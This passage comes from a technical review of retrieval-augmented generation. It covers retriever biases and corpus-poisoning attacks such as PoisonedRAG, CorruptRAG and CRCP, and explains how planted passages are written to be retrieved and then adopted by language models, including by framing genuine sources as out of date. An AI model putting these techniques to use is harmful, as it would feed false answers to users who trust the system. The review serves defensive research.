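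The false sentence seems to have helped the foil. In all five retrievers trained on labelled questions, the preference for the foil became more consistent once it contained a wrong answer. For Dragon+, t went from −40.94 to −55.16, where a negative value means a preference for the foil. These retrievers probably score a passage somewhat higher when it contains text that looks like an answer, whether that text is "published by Electronic Arts" or "published by Ubisoft". Training a retriever to give more weight to whether a passage contains an answer would therefore not be enough to keep out false answers.

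### What the wrong passage does to the answer

Fayyaz and colleagues then gave the passages to two language models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and measured how often each answered correctly.

| Passage supplied | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| True answer among unrelated sentences | 93.6% | 88.0% |
| None | 64.8% | 52.0% |
| Foil without an answer | 62.8% | 44.0% |
| Foil with a false answer | 30.8% | 32.0% |

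The unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town had lowered the true passage's ranking, but they had little effect on the language models' answers. When given the foil without an answer, GPT-4o was about as accurate as with no passage. The foil did harm mainly by keeping GPT-4o from seeing the evidence, which would have raised its accuracy by about 30 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini was 8 points less accurate with the foil than with no passage, and Fayyaz and colleagues say that models sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information.

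The false answer lowered scores much more. GPT-4o scored 34 points lower than it did with no passage, and GPT-4o-mini scored 20 points lower, which left the two almost level. GPT-4o had more to lose because it answered more questions correctly without a passage. But each model received only one passage and was told to answer from it. In practice, a RAG system usually supplies several passages, so the model might also have received the true one.

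### Compression, or habits from training?

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that retrievers prefer short passages because they compress a whole passage into one vector. Some retrievers average the vectors of all the words, and others use the vector of a single marker at the start of the text. With either method, unrelated content in a longer passage can dilute the evidence.

A small calculation shows how much unrelated sentences can dilute the evidence in a passage. Suppose each sentence has a vector of two numbers. The question and the evidence sentence both have the vector (1, 0), and each unrelated sentence has the vector (0, 1). Averaging the evidence sentence with eight unrelated ones gives (1/9, 8/9), whose cosine with the question is 1/√65, or about 0.12. With only one unrelated sentence, the cosine is about 0.71. A passage that stays on the subject but lacks the answer might have the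 vector (0.8, 0.6), and its cosine of 0.8 would beat both. Real encoders process the sentences together before averaging, so the effect doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly.

*Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026) offers some support for this explanation from newer models. Its method draws on evidence from individual tokens rather than the final vector alone. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B on LongMemEval, a test of finding information in past conversations, the method raised the share of relevant items in the top ten from 59.2% to 95.9%. The model had evidently encoded details that its single vector left out. Part of the gain reflects a poor starting point, though, since the much smaller Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B reached 84.8% on the same test with its ordinary vector.

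Compression is a less convincing explanation for ColBERTv2's result. The model keeps a separate vector for every token, so eight unrelated sentences shouldn't obscure the ninth, but it chose correctly only 7.6% of the time. This may be because it gives higher scores to passages whose words resemble those in the question. The foil repeats the game's title from the question, which doesn't contain the word "Ubisoft."

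There is good evidence that position bias has a different cause, the training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models of varied design on questions about Wikipedia articles. They used three training sets of about 41,000 examples each, with the answers in the first, middle or last third of each article. All eight models came to favour whichever part their training set emphasised. In MS MARCO, which many developers use to train retrievers, the relevant text clusters near the start.

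The training loss explains why this can happen. It rewards any feature that separates matching passages from the others, so if the answer usually comes early, text near the beginning becomes a useful shortcut. Yu and colleagues removed the shortcut with a fourth training set that drew equally on all three parts. They measured the remaining preference by

PSI = 1 − (score at the worst position / score at the best position)

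which is 0 for a retriever that does equally well wherever the answer lies. One model, ModernBERT-base, had a PSI of 0.433 after training on early answers and 0.088 after balanced training, and its average search quality improved slightly. Across the tests, balanced training cut the measure by 56–87%. Some models kept traces of the tendencies they had before retrieval training, but a preference that developers can largely remove by changing the examples can't be an unavoidable result of using one vector.

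### Artificial passages and older retrievers

Ordinary web pages don't put a fact about a video game between two identical descriptions of a Nigerian town. A passage that is eight-ninths about something else is also less relevant to the question by the usual standard. The combined test changes length, position, repetition and the amount of unrelated text at once, so its results can't show how much each contributed. The foil is more realistic, since many pages repeat a product's name in the title and heading before saying anything about it.

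The same retrievers do far better on ordinary text. On Natural Questions, with about 2.7 million passages to search, Dragon RoBERTa ranked 75% of the relevant passages in its top ten, and the original Contriever ranked 41% there. The scores below 10% therefore describe a worst case. They matter for security because an attacker can deliberately give a planted passage every favoured feature. But the attacker usually can't control how the true passage is written, and the foil's advantage would be smaller if that passage were clean and well written.

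Most of the retrievers are also small and date from 2021 to 2023. ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model from 2025, scored only 8.0%, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) repeated the combined test on three of the older retriever types and got nearly the same results, from 0.0% to 2.0%.

Having a language model rephrase the question before the search barely helped, with a best result of 3.6%. Another method, HyDE, has a language model write a made-up passage that might answer the question, then searches for real passages similar to it. This raised COCO-DR from 2.0% to 20.0%, but RetroMAE reached only 2.8%. The highest score, 26.0%, came from a version in which the language model first trained on the article containing the evidence, an advantage an operator wouldn't normally have.

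Other results from Goyal and colleagues show that a lower t-statistic doesn't always mean a weaker preference. Rephrasing the questions cut the average t for the separate preferences by 54%, but it also made the retrievers more sensitive to position and repetition, as measured by how closely scores tracked each feature. The t-statistic fell mainly because the rephrased questions made the scores noisier, which raises s in the formula.

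The evidence is less direct for current embedding models. In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured position preferences in ten of them, using documents in ten languages. The average PSI was only 0.18 in documents of up to 512 tokens, but 0.41 in documents of about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it rose from 0.12 to 0.34. PSI compares the best of 20 positions with the worst, so some of each figure is probably noise. Most of the models favoured the beginning, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end, and Zeng and colleagues found no clear link with model size or design. An operator who splits documents into short passages should see little of this effect.

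Large retrievers may also weigh answers differently from the models in the combined test. Avigad and colleagues found that Qwen3-Embedding-8B has a search-by-answer bias, which is nearly the opposite of ignoring the answer, so the older models' figures of 0.4–2.4% are a poor guide to how it would handle the foil. *ExecRetrieval* reports that in code search, where correctness can be judged more strictly, leading retrievers frequently rank faulty near-copies of a program above the correct version.

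### Do retrievers favour machine-written text?

Retrievers may also favor a passage depending on who or what wrote it. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers rank text from language models above human text with the same meaning, an effect they named source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite human passages without changing their content, mixed the two versions and checked which one the retrievers ranked higher. A popular explanation was that language models write more predictable text, with lower perplexity, and that retrievers score predictable text as more relevant.

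Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the effect but found that every retriever showing it had been trained on MS MARCO. They therefore tested Contriever before and after that training. On a set of Google queries, the untrained version ranked the correct human passage first for 23.5% of questions and the machine version first for 19.6%. After training on MS MARCO, the preference reversed, with figures of 25.9% and 32.5%. Other retrievers without such training preferred human passages on some datasets and machine versions on others.

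They also tested the perplexity explanation by measuring how predictable each passage was to the retriever's own network. Perplexity identified the relevant passage about as often as chance, which suggests it explains little of the preference.

A larger study supports the link with training. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They scored each from −1, when machine-written text fills the top five places, to 1, when human text does. All five retrievers trained mainly on labelled search data had negative scores on every dataset, meaning they leaned towards machine text, although several scores were too close to zero to be statistically significant. The five general-purpose embedding models, which date from 2022 to 2024, were mixed: GTE favoured machine text on 13 datasets,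 while BCE favoured human text on 12.

Machine-written passages in these datasets are often shorter, so the preference for short passages could explain the result. Huang and colleagues made the machine versions longer than the human ones, and the five retrievers still preferred the machine versions. The effect ranged from −0.010 to −0.340.

Their explanation resembles the one for position. In MS MARCO, the passages people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Machine-written text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns these features as shortcuts will also favour it. Perplexity alone correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores, at −0.033 or closer to zero, which fits Xion and Nejdl's result. The shift in the vectors from human to machine text lined up better with the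 shift from irrelevant to relevant passages. Removing that shared component from the vectors reduced the preference, as did training with negatives that matched the relevant passages in style.

The rewritten passages in these studies kept the meaning of the originals, so the retrievers were responding to style, not falsehood. Using a language model to write a passage may give it a small advantage with some retrievers, whether the passage is false or accurate.

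## How does a poisoned passage get through the pipeline?

A planted passage misleads people only if the system retrieves it and the language model then repeats its claim. Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG to meet both conditions. The passage must rank among the top-k results for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition) and then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

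### The retrieval and generation conditions

To meet the retrieval condition, a planted passage has to beat only one score. If s_k is the score of the k-th best genuine passage for question Q, a single planted passage P enters the top-k when

S(Q,P) > s_k

The false passage in the Harwick Bridge example passes this test even when k is 1. Millions of other passages in the corpus make no difference unless they also score close to the top. The attacker has an advantage because they write the planted text for one question, while people writing genuine pages usually have no particular question in mind.

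Whether a planted passage meets the generation condition depends on the language model and the rest of its context. Zou and colleagues simplify the test by checking whether a model gives the attacker's chosen answer when that passage is its only context. They reason that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

A poisoned passage must match the question closely enough to be retrieved, and it must also make a false claim. These conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which makes no false claim. Zou and colleagues therefore give each planted text two parts, one to match the question and one to make the claim.

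They tested the attack on 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets, Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA and MS MARCO. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer for each question. The attacker then added five texts per question to the corpora, which held about 2.7 million texts for NQ, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS MARCO. Contriever retrieved the top five passages, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answer. Without an attack, this system correctly answered 70% of the questions from NQ, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO.

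The table compares PoisonedRAG in its black-box form, where the attacker has no access to the retriever, with planted texts written to meet only one of the two conditions. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of the top five retrieved passages that were planted.

| Planted text | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 97% / 96% | 99% / 100% | 91% / 89% |
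| The question alone | 3% / 100% | 6% / 100% | 2% / 100% |
| Meaningless text tuned to the retriever | 1% / 99% | 1% / 100% | 3% / 97% |
| Text tuned to the language model only | 2% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Plain false text, not tuned for retrieval | 69% / 48% | 100% / 99% | 57% / 36% |

Text that filled nearly every retrieval slot but made no false claim succeeded in only 1–6% of cases. Text tuned only to the language model did no better, because the retriever never returned it.

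Plain false text did surprisingly well on NQ, where it filled about half the slots and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA it filled almost all of them and succeeded every time, so matching the text to the question added nothing. HotpotQA questions tend to name particular people and works, and a text that answers such a question will probably repeat those names anyway. Of the texts tested, plain false text is also the closest to an honest mistake, although a real corpus would rarely contain five passages with the same mistake.

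White-box access to the retriever made little difference. With PaLM 2, success was 97% on NQ, 94% on HotpotQA and 90% on MS MARCO. The black-box attack also worked on seven other language models, with success rates of 88–98%. When Zou and colleagues used the 21-million-passage copy of Wikipedia as the corpus, success was 94–100%. This fits the formula above, since most of the added passages are irrelevant to the question.

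An attacker doesn't have to predict a user's exact words. When GPT-4 reworded the questions after the texts were in place, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time on NQ, 93% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS MARCO. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) tests separately whether planted text is retrieved. On two datasets, a small BGE retriever always returned texts that only repeated the question. On 162 long scientific queries, a system that combined two kinds of search still returned planted text 39.5% of the time when the text contained just two randomly chosen words from the query.

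Of 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, only 0.3% retrieved any planted text, and none of the answers changed. An operator who tracks overall accuracy would therefore be unlikely to notice the attack.

### What happens when genuine passages compete

The attacker in the main experiment plants five texts, and the system retrieves five. On HotpotQA, all five retrieved texts were planted, so the model never saw a genuine passage. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that this setup tests whether a model follows the text it receives, while the harder problem is weighing conflicting evidence.

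Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They examined 50 NQ questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages retrieved by a clean system were relevant. Five planted texts would outnumber the relevant passages even if the system kept every relevant one. Planting that many also takes more effort and makes detection more likely.

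Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeds less often once the system retrieves more passages than the attacker planted. When the system retrieved 50 passages, about 10% of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Karpukhin and colleagues gave 20 to 100 as the typical range for k, the number of passages retrieved, so 41% is arguably a more realistic figure than 99%.

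The 41% may include answers that the attack didn't cause. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran PoisonedRAG with Llama-3-8B and also recorded the model's answers before any poisoning. The attacker's answer already appeared in 17% of the clean HotpotQA answers, compared with 2% on NQ. Some HotpotQA questions ask which of two things fits a description, and a correct reply may well mention both.

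Their rerun also shows how much genuine evidence helps. With one planted text per question, they sorted the 100 HotpotQA questions by how much of the supporting evidence remained in the top five:

| Supporting evidence still in the top five | Questions | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 10 (48%) |
| Some | 57 | 31 (54%) |
| None | 22 | 19 (86%) |

The groups may differ in other ways, since questions whose evidence is hard to retrieve may also be hard to answer. Pushing genuine passages out of the top five helps the attacker but isn't necessary, because the attack still succeeded about half the time when all the evidence was retrieved.

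The number of searches also affects how often an attack succeeds. Zou and colleagues attacked an agent, a system in which the language model decides what to look up and can search repeatedly. Their success rate fell to 72% on NQ, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO.

### Attacks that plant a single passage

Zhang and colleagues allowed the attacker only one text per question. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG had a 52% success rate on NQ with GPT-4o, while their own attack, CorruptRAG, reached 85–89%. A CorruptRAG passage gives the false answer and describes sources with the correct answer as out of date, so the attacker has to know the correct answer in advance.

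Other researchers have since tested both attacks with one planted text. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) reran PoisonedRAG as a baseline for a new attack. Korn tested CorruptRAG on 921 NQ questions where the ten retrieved passages included correct evidence before the attack. Two of the studies also report a stricter score, for which another language model judged whether the answer endorsed the attacker's claim or only mentioned it.

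| Attack on NQ | Tested by | Generator | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 52% |
| PoisonedRAG | Dahal and Xiong | Llama-3-8B | 64% (42% endorsed) |
| PoisonedRAG | Qian | Llama-2-7B | 64% (48% endorsed) |
| CorruptRAG | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 85–89% |
| CorruptRAG | Korn | GPT-5-mini | 82% |

Korn's figure covers only questions the system answered correctly before the attack, so it excludes answers that would have been wrong anyway. GPT-5-mini is also the newest generator in the table. The result is good evidence that one poisoned passage among ten can be enough for the attack to succeed, even with a fairly recent model.

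CorruptRAG's advantage comes from the generation condition. In Zhang and colleagues' NQ test, the retriever returned PoisonedRAG's text for 99% of questions and CorruptRAG's for 98%. But when they added more correct passages to the model's input, PoisonedRAG's success with GPT-4o-mini dropped from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's dropped from 95–97% to about 80%. A majority of correct passages can outweigh PoisonedRAG's passage, which states a false answer, but CorruptRAG's passage gives the model a reason to discount that majority.

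Korn reached the same conclusion by comparing CorruptRAG with a naturally written passage that only contradicted the truth. In three of the four system designs tested, most of CorruptRAG's advantage came from how it framed the other sources, not from better retrieval. Success also depended heavily on the design, falling to 24.4% in a system where the model works piece by piece through a large set of documents on the topic.

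*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, another single-passage attack, which targets harder questions that combine several facts. It reports higher success than earlier attacks on six language models. According to Korn, AuthChain relies on linked pieces of evidence and authoritative language. *ToxicRAG* (2026) compares a newer attack with PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and AuthChain. The newer attack's success changed less than CorruptRAG's as the corpus grew from 1,000 to 100,000 documents, though this comparison comes from a single run.

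### What splitting and reranking do to older attacks

Most of these tests send the retriever's top results straight to the language model. Many working systems also split documents into passages and rerank the candidates. Nie and colleagues compared four attacks with and without these steps. These are the success rates on NQ with GPT-4o:

| Attack | Retriever only | With splitting and reranking |
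|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP, their own attack | 93% | 92% |

PoisonedRAG did about as badly on the other two datasets, at 17% on HotpotQA and 15% on MS MARCO. In the simple system, it had cut the share of NQ responses containing the correct answer from 46% to 33%, but in the full system the share was 40%.

Nie and colleagues say the drop occurs because the attacker makes a whole document resemble the question, but the system scores pieces of it. Suppose the software splits a planted text about the Harwick Bridge in two. One piece names the bridge and matches the question but gives no date. The other says "it opened in 1913" without naming the bridge. The first piece meets the retrieval condition and the second might meet the generation condition, but neither meets both.

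They measure the damage with the signal retention rate, which compares the best piece of a planted document with the whole:

SRR = (highest score of any piece) / (score of the whole document)

A value of 1 means that splitting did not weaken the attack. PoisonedRAG's median was 0.32 with pieces of 128 characters, or roughly 20 words. All its documents fell below 0.70, the estimated level at which a reranker reliably keeps a piece. The reranker then adds a second obstacle, because a fragment containing an incomplete thought is neither coherent nor a clear answer.

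This account is plausible for long planted documents, but it fits the original PoisonedRAG less well. Zou and colleagues asked for false statements of about 30 words. With the question added, such a text is around 250 characters long and would usually fit inside a 512-character piece, so its retention rate should be close to 1. Nie and colleagues' figures imply a median rate of about 0.71 for pieces of that size, so their planted documents were probably longer.

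Reranking should also do little to stop a short text that plainly answers the question. The fall from 88% to 13% is therefore hard to explain for PoisonedRAG as Zou and colleagues designed it, and the result needs independent replication.

The closest independent test found a much smaller effect. Qian's attack, SilentRetrieval, starts from a real passage on the topic, changes it while keeping it fluent, and adds a false claim. Using a small reranker lowered the attack's success rate on NQ from 57.5% to 46.8%. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model classified the answer as endorsing the false claim.

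Qian also reports how often the planted passage was among the five that the language model read, which makes it possible to separate the two conditions:

| Pipeline | Planted passage in top five | Success | Success ÷ presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 76.8% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Dense retriever and reranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% |
| Dense and keyword search | 68.1% | 52.3% | 77% |
| Dense and keyword search, with reranker | 54.7% | 41.5% | 76% |

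The ratio in the last column hardly changes. Reranking kept some planted passages from reaching the model, but those that got through seem to have been as persuasive as before. The ratio is approximate because a few attacks may have succeeded without the planted passage reaching the model.

Keyword search gives similarly uneven protection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that combining it with vector search blocked every tested attack that paired text tuned to the vector retriever with a second planted document. In Qian's test, the same kind of combination lowered attack success by only about five points. Text tuned to one retriever's vectors may share few words with the question, in which case keyword search will rank it low. But a planted text that repeats the question's words will rank well in both kinds of search. According to *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant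 Corpus Poisoning*, such repetition causes most of the damage to BM25 rankings.

A bigger corpus can make poisoning less effective if it brings in more competing passages. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and found them much less effective on expanded versions of the standard datasets. In Qian's experiment, enlarging the corpus from 100,000 to 21 million passages cut the attack's success rate from 59.8% to 41.5%. PoisonedRAG had reached 95% on NQ questions with a corpus of the same size, but it used five planted texts instead of one and was scored more leniently.

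### Attacks written for the whole pipeline

Splitting and reranking weakened attacks that weren't designed to handle them, so Nie and colleagues built an adaptive attack called CRCP. It adjusts the planted text using stand-in models similar to the victim's retriever and reranker, and accounts for several ways of splitting a document. Each piece is meant to make sense and carry the false answer by itself. The attacker doesn't need the victim's models or its exact passage length.

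In the full pipeline, CRCP succeeded on 92% of NQ questions with GPT-4o. Its success rate ranged from 89% to 96% across three datasets and six language models. Splitting documents into very short pieces reduced its success, and so did "late chunking", in which the system processes the whole document before splitting it, so that each piece's vector also reflects the surrounding text. Even with both, the success rate stayed above 70%.

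A version of CRCP designed only for the retriever succeeded 14% of the time, about the same as PoisonedRAG. This supports the view that the attack has to suit the later stages too. Which part of the design matters most is less clear. Nie and colleagues say that removing the reranker objective lowered success the most, but in their own results success fell to 56% without it and to 43% without the part that keeps each piece coherent.

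CRCP was also tested against four published defences, which check or filter retrieved passages or change how the model uses them. On NQ with GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 92% to 84% with InstructRAG, 78% with SeCon-RAG, 73% with Astute RAG and 69% with TrustRAG. CRCP wasn't designed to evade these defences, so an attack that was might succeed more often.

A reranker scores how well a passage answers the question, not whether it is true, so it protects against poisoning only incidentally. Older planted texts ranked low because they were fragmentary or awkward. A clear, self-contained false passage avoids those faults and may even rank above a genuine one that gives the answer only in passing.

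In both studies, attackers recovered some of the success they lost to reranking, but Qian's adaptive attack gained much less than CRCP. Taking the reranker into account raised success from 46.8% to 51.2% and increased the time needed to produce each document from 15 minutes to 42. Qian's method also had to keep the text fluent and could use only one document per question. Larger rerankers kept out somewhat more of the original attack's passages, but Qian didn't test an adaptive attack against them.

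Fluent text is also more likely to get past the people who maintain a corpus. Qian had ten annotators with research experience in the field rate 150 documents of each kind. They flagged 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's documents as suspicious, compared with 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's and 7.3% of genuine ones.

### When a mention counts as a success

Nie and colleagues report an accuracy of 32.6% and an attack success rate of 88.2% for PoisonedRAG in the simple system. These add up to 120.8%, even though each question has one correct answer and the attacker wants a different one. This oddity affects how to read most of the success rates above.

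The sum can exceed 100% because the scores aren't exclusive. A response counts as accurate if the correct answer appears anywhere in it, and it can also count as a successful attack if it contains the attacker's answer. If both scores cover the same questions, the overlap is at least

32.6% + 88.2% − 100% = 20.8%

At least a fifth of the responses, or nearly two-thirds of those scored as accurate, therefore counted both ways. Some may have reported that the sources disagree, and others may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it. Such responses don't necessarily mislead the user.

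Zou and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the response contained the attacker's answer, but they checked this method by reading the responses. On NQ, text matching gave a success rate of 97% for both PaLM 2 and GPT-4, while their manual count gave 98% for PaLM 2 and 92% for GPT-4. Text matching seems to have been a reasonable shortcut in their system.

Dahal and Xiong found a much larger gap when they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With five planted texts on NQ, the attacker's answer appeared in 92 of 100 responses, but the judge classified only 59 as endorsing it. It marked another 25 as uncertain, so the true number could be well above 59. Its definite verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 64 of 69 cases.

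The choice of score matters most when a defence is running, because some defences lead the model to discuss the suspicious claim openly. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of TrustRAG against one planted text on HotpotQA. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses with or without the defence, so text matching showed no effect, but the number of responses that the judge counted as endorsing the answer fell from 35 to 11. Nie and colleagues' figure of 69% for TrustRAG may therefore be much higher than the share of responses that endorsed the false answer.

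## What does the language model do with false passages?

Zou and colleagues' two conditions, retrieval and generation, can also be written as probabilities. Let r be the chance that a false passage is among those the model receives, and a the chance that the model then adopts its claim. The chance of the planted answer is

P(planted answer) = r × a

If the retriever returns the false passage for 60% of the targeted questions (r = 0.6) and the model adopts it in half of those cases (a = 0.5), the attack succeeds on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, or 30% of them. A retriever that halves r or a model that halves a would reduce this to 15%.

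Lowering either r or a prevents fewer wrong answers when the other is already low. Halving r from 0.6 to 0.3 prevents 15 wrong answers per 100 questions when a is 0.5, but only 3 when a is 0.1. Whether better language models make the retriever's reliability matter less therefore depends on how low a has become, and for which questions.

The formula leaves out cases where the model would have given the attacker's answer anyway, as Dahal and Xiong found for some HotpotQA questions. The value of *a* is also not fixed for a given model, because it varies with the passage, the other passages and the question. Some questions raise both factors at once. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) observes that when a question contains a false premise, retrievers tend to fetch documents that support it, so the model gets slanted evidence along with a leading question.

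Qian's results imply that *a* is about 0.75 in four pipelines. Most of the newer studies give the false passages directly to the model or make sure the retriever returns them, so they mainly measure *a*.

### When the right documents are missing

The most favourable results for current models come from a test of missing evidence. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 questions from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source, and used the cited pages as the documents the retriever should find. A fifth of the questions contain a false premise, such as a wrong surname or date. Eight language models each received the top five documents from an OpenAI retriever and a prompt that encouraged them to say "I don't know" when appropriate.

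Retrieval reduced the differences in accuracy between models. Without documents, GPT-5 answered 39.4% of the ordinary single-step questions correctly and Llama-4-Scout answered 7.7%. With documents, they reached 83.5% and 73.5%.

Do and colleagues then separated the questions for which the retriever had found all the cited documents from those for which it had missed at least one. Each cell shows the percentage of answers that were correct, wrong and declined:

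| Model | All cited documents found | At least one missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7 / 15.5 / 1.8 | 55.4 / 18.1 / 26.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.4 / 16.6 / 4.0 | 45.3 / 15.4 / 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2 / 22.4 / 3.4 | 38.4 / 31.0 / 30.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7 / 20.3 / 10.0 | 29.7 / 18.3 / 52.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 70.2 / 25.7 / 4.1 | 33.3 / 36.6 / 30.1 |

When retrieval failed, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 27 points, but its share of wrong answers rose by less than 3 points because it mostly declined to answer. Do and colleagues conclude that frontier models are already highly reliable readers and that the retriever is the bottleneck. Adding a reranker improved the models' answers, which supports their conclusion about the retriever.

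The results look less reassuring for the questions a model answered. GPT-5 got 16% of these wrong when retrieval worked and 25% when it failed, compared with 23% and 45% for GPT-4.1. The false premises probably caused some of the errors, since GPT-5 detected 50.5% of those premises and GPT-4.1 only 2.8%.

The label "missed" is also imprecise, because the other retrieved documents must often have contained the answer or enough to work it out. Among the ordinary questions that GPT-5 had answered wrongly without documents and for which the retriever missed a cited document, GPT-5 answered 53.7% correctly with the retrieved documents.

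More importantly, nobody planted false documents in this test, so it shows that models often detect missing evidence but not whether they can detect false evidence. The bottleneck it identifies is a retriever's ability to find relevant documents, which is different from telling true documents from false ones.

With more retrieved documents, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often. A longer list of passages seems to make a model more likely to answer, whether or not the list includes the right document.

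### When the documents are wrong

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested false documents directly. They turned 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam covering 57 subjects, into short reference articles that state the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, then produced corrupted versions of each article. Five models answered 700 of the questions, each time with the top five passages from one kind of article. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three levels of severity for each kind of corruption:

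| Articles supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 86.7% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Correct, with off-topic filler | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Correct answer, then a contradiction | 89.2% | 51.0% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Wrong answer only | 74.7% | 52.2% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
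| All versions mixed | 95.0% | 82.4% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

The five models score nearly the same when given correct articles but differ by up to 47 points when given wrong ones. An operator who tests a system only on a clean corpus would therefore learn almost nothing about how it handles false text.

Each set of corrupted articles contains one article per question, so at most one of the five retrieved passages can have been about the question. That one passage was enough to lower Qwen3-32B's score to 29.9%, 53 points below its score with no articles. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 4 points lower than it did with no articles, so it seems to have relied largely on knowledge from its training.

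Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy without retrieval doesn't predict how well it resists false articles, since Qwen3-32B scored higher than Opus 4.6 without articles but 45 points lower with false ones. The no-article scores may be unreliable, because that ordering is surprising and the scoring program counted only the first option letter it found in each reply. But this scoring method is unlikely to explain the 45-point gap. A Claude model also generated all the corrupted text, which might have helped Claude models resist it, although Sonnet 4 did poorly.

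Yang and colleagues say in one place that the filler replaced the article's content and in another that it was added to it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% with these articles and 42.3% with no articles, so the correct answer must still have been in them. The filler row therefore shows that padding does little harm when a passage also contains the answer.

Merely irrelevant passages have less consistent effects. In Fayyaz and colleagues' test, a passage without the answer barely affected GPT-4o's accuracy. But Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that when any passage was present, relevant or not, six language models failed in over 60% of cases to give an answer they could produce without one. Irrelevant passages can evidently cause errors, but they don't supply a particular wrong answer for the model to repeat.

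About 79% of the retrieved passages in the last row's condition were corrupted, but half the corrupted versions contain only filler or a mistyped number and still mark the correct option. Another quarter state both the correct answer and a wrong one. If the retriever drew on all the versions evenly, only about 20% of the retrieved passages would have given only a wrong answer. The last row therefore also doesn't show that models can withstand a corpus made up mostly of falsehoods.

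### Correct answers that a model abandons

A drop in accuracy can hide what happened on the questions a model could already answer. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, isolated those questions. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, first without any passages. GPT-4o got 74 right and Llama 49. Both then answered again with three passages, which were either clean extracts from Wikipedia or false explanations written by Llama. The table shows how often each model lost an answer it had got right without passages:

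| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 2 clean, 1 false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 1 clean, 2 false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o lost 42 of its 74 correct answers when all the passages were false, but it also lost 28 when all of them were clean. The extra loss from false text was therefore 14 questions, or 19 percentage points, compared with the headline figure of 56.8%. The clean passages came from an automatic keyword search, and nobody checked that they contained the answer. The questions were about common misconceptions, so some of the clean passages may well have discussed the misconception.

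In another respect, the comparison understates the harm. Yigit-Sert rated how confidently each response was worded, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.607 points higher with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages can't have averaged more than 0.393. Many of those 28 losses must therefore have been vague or doubtful replies, which a reader is more likely to notice than the confident errors that made up most of the 42.

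For example, when asked whether a pen or a sword is more useful in a physical fight, the model chose the sword both without passages and with clean ones. With false passages, it chose the pen for its "versatility, adaptability, and ability to deliver precise strikes." The study is small and both models are old, but the prompt instructed them to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted.

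### Health questions and the way people ask them

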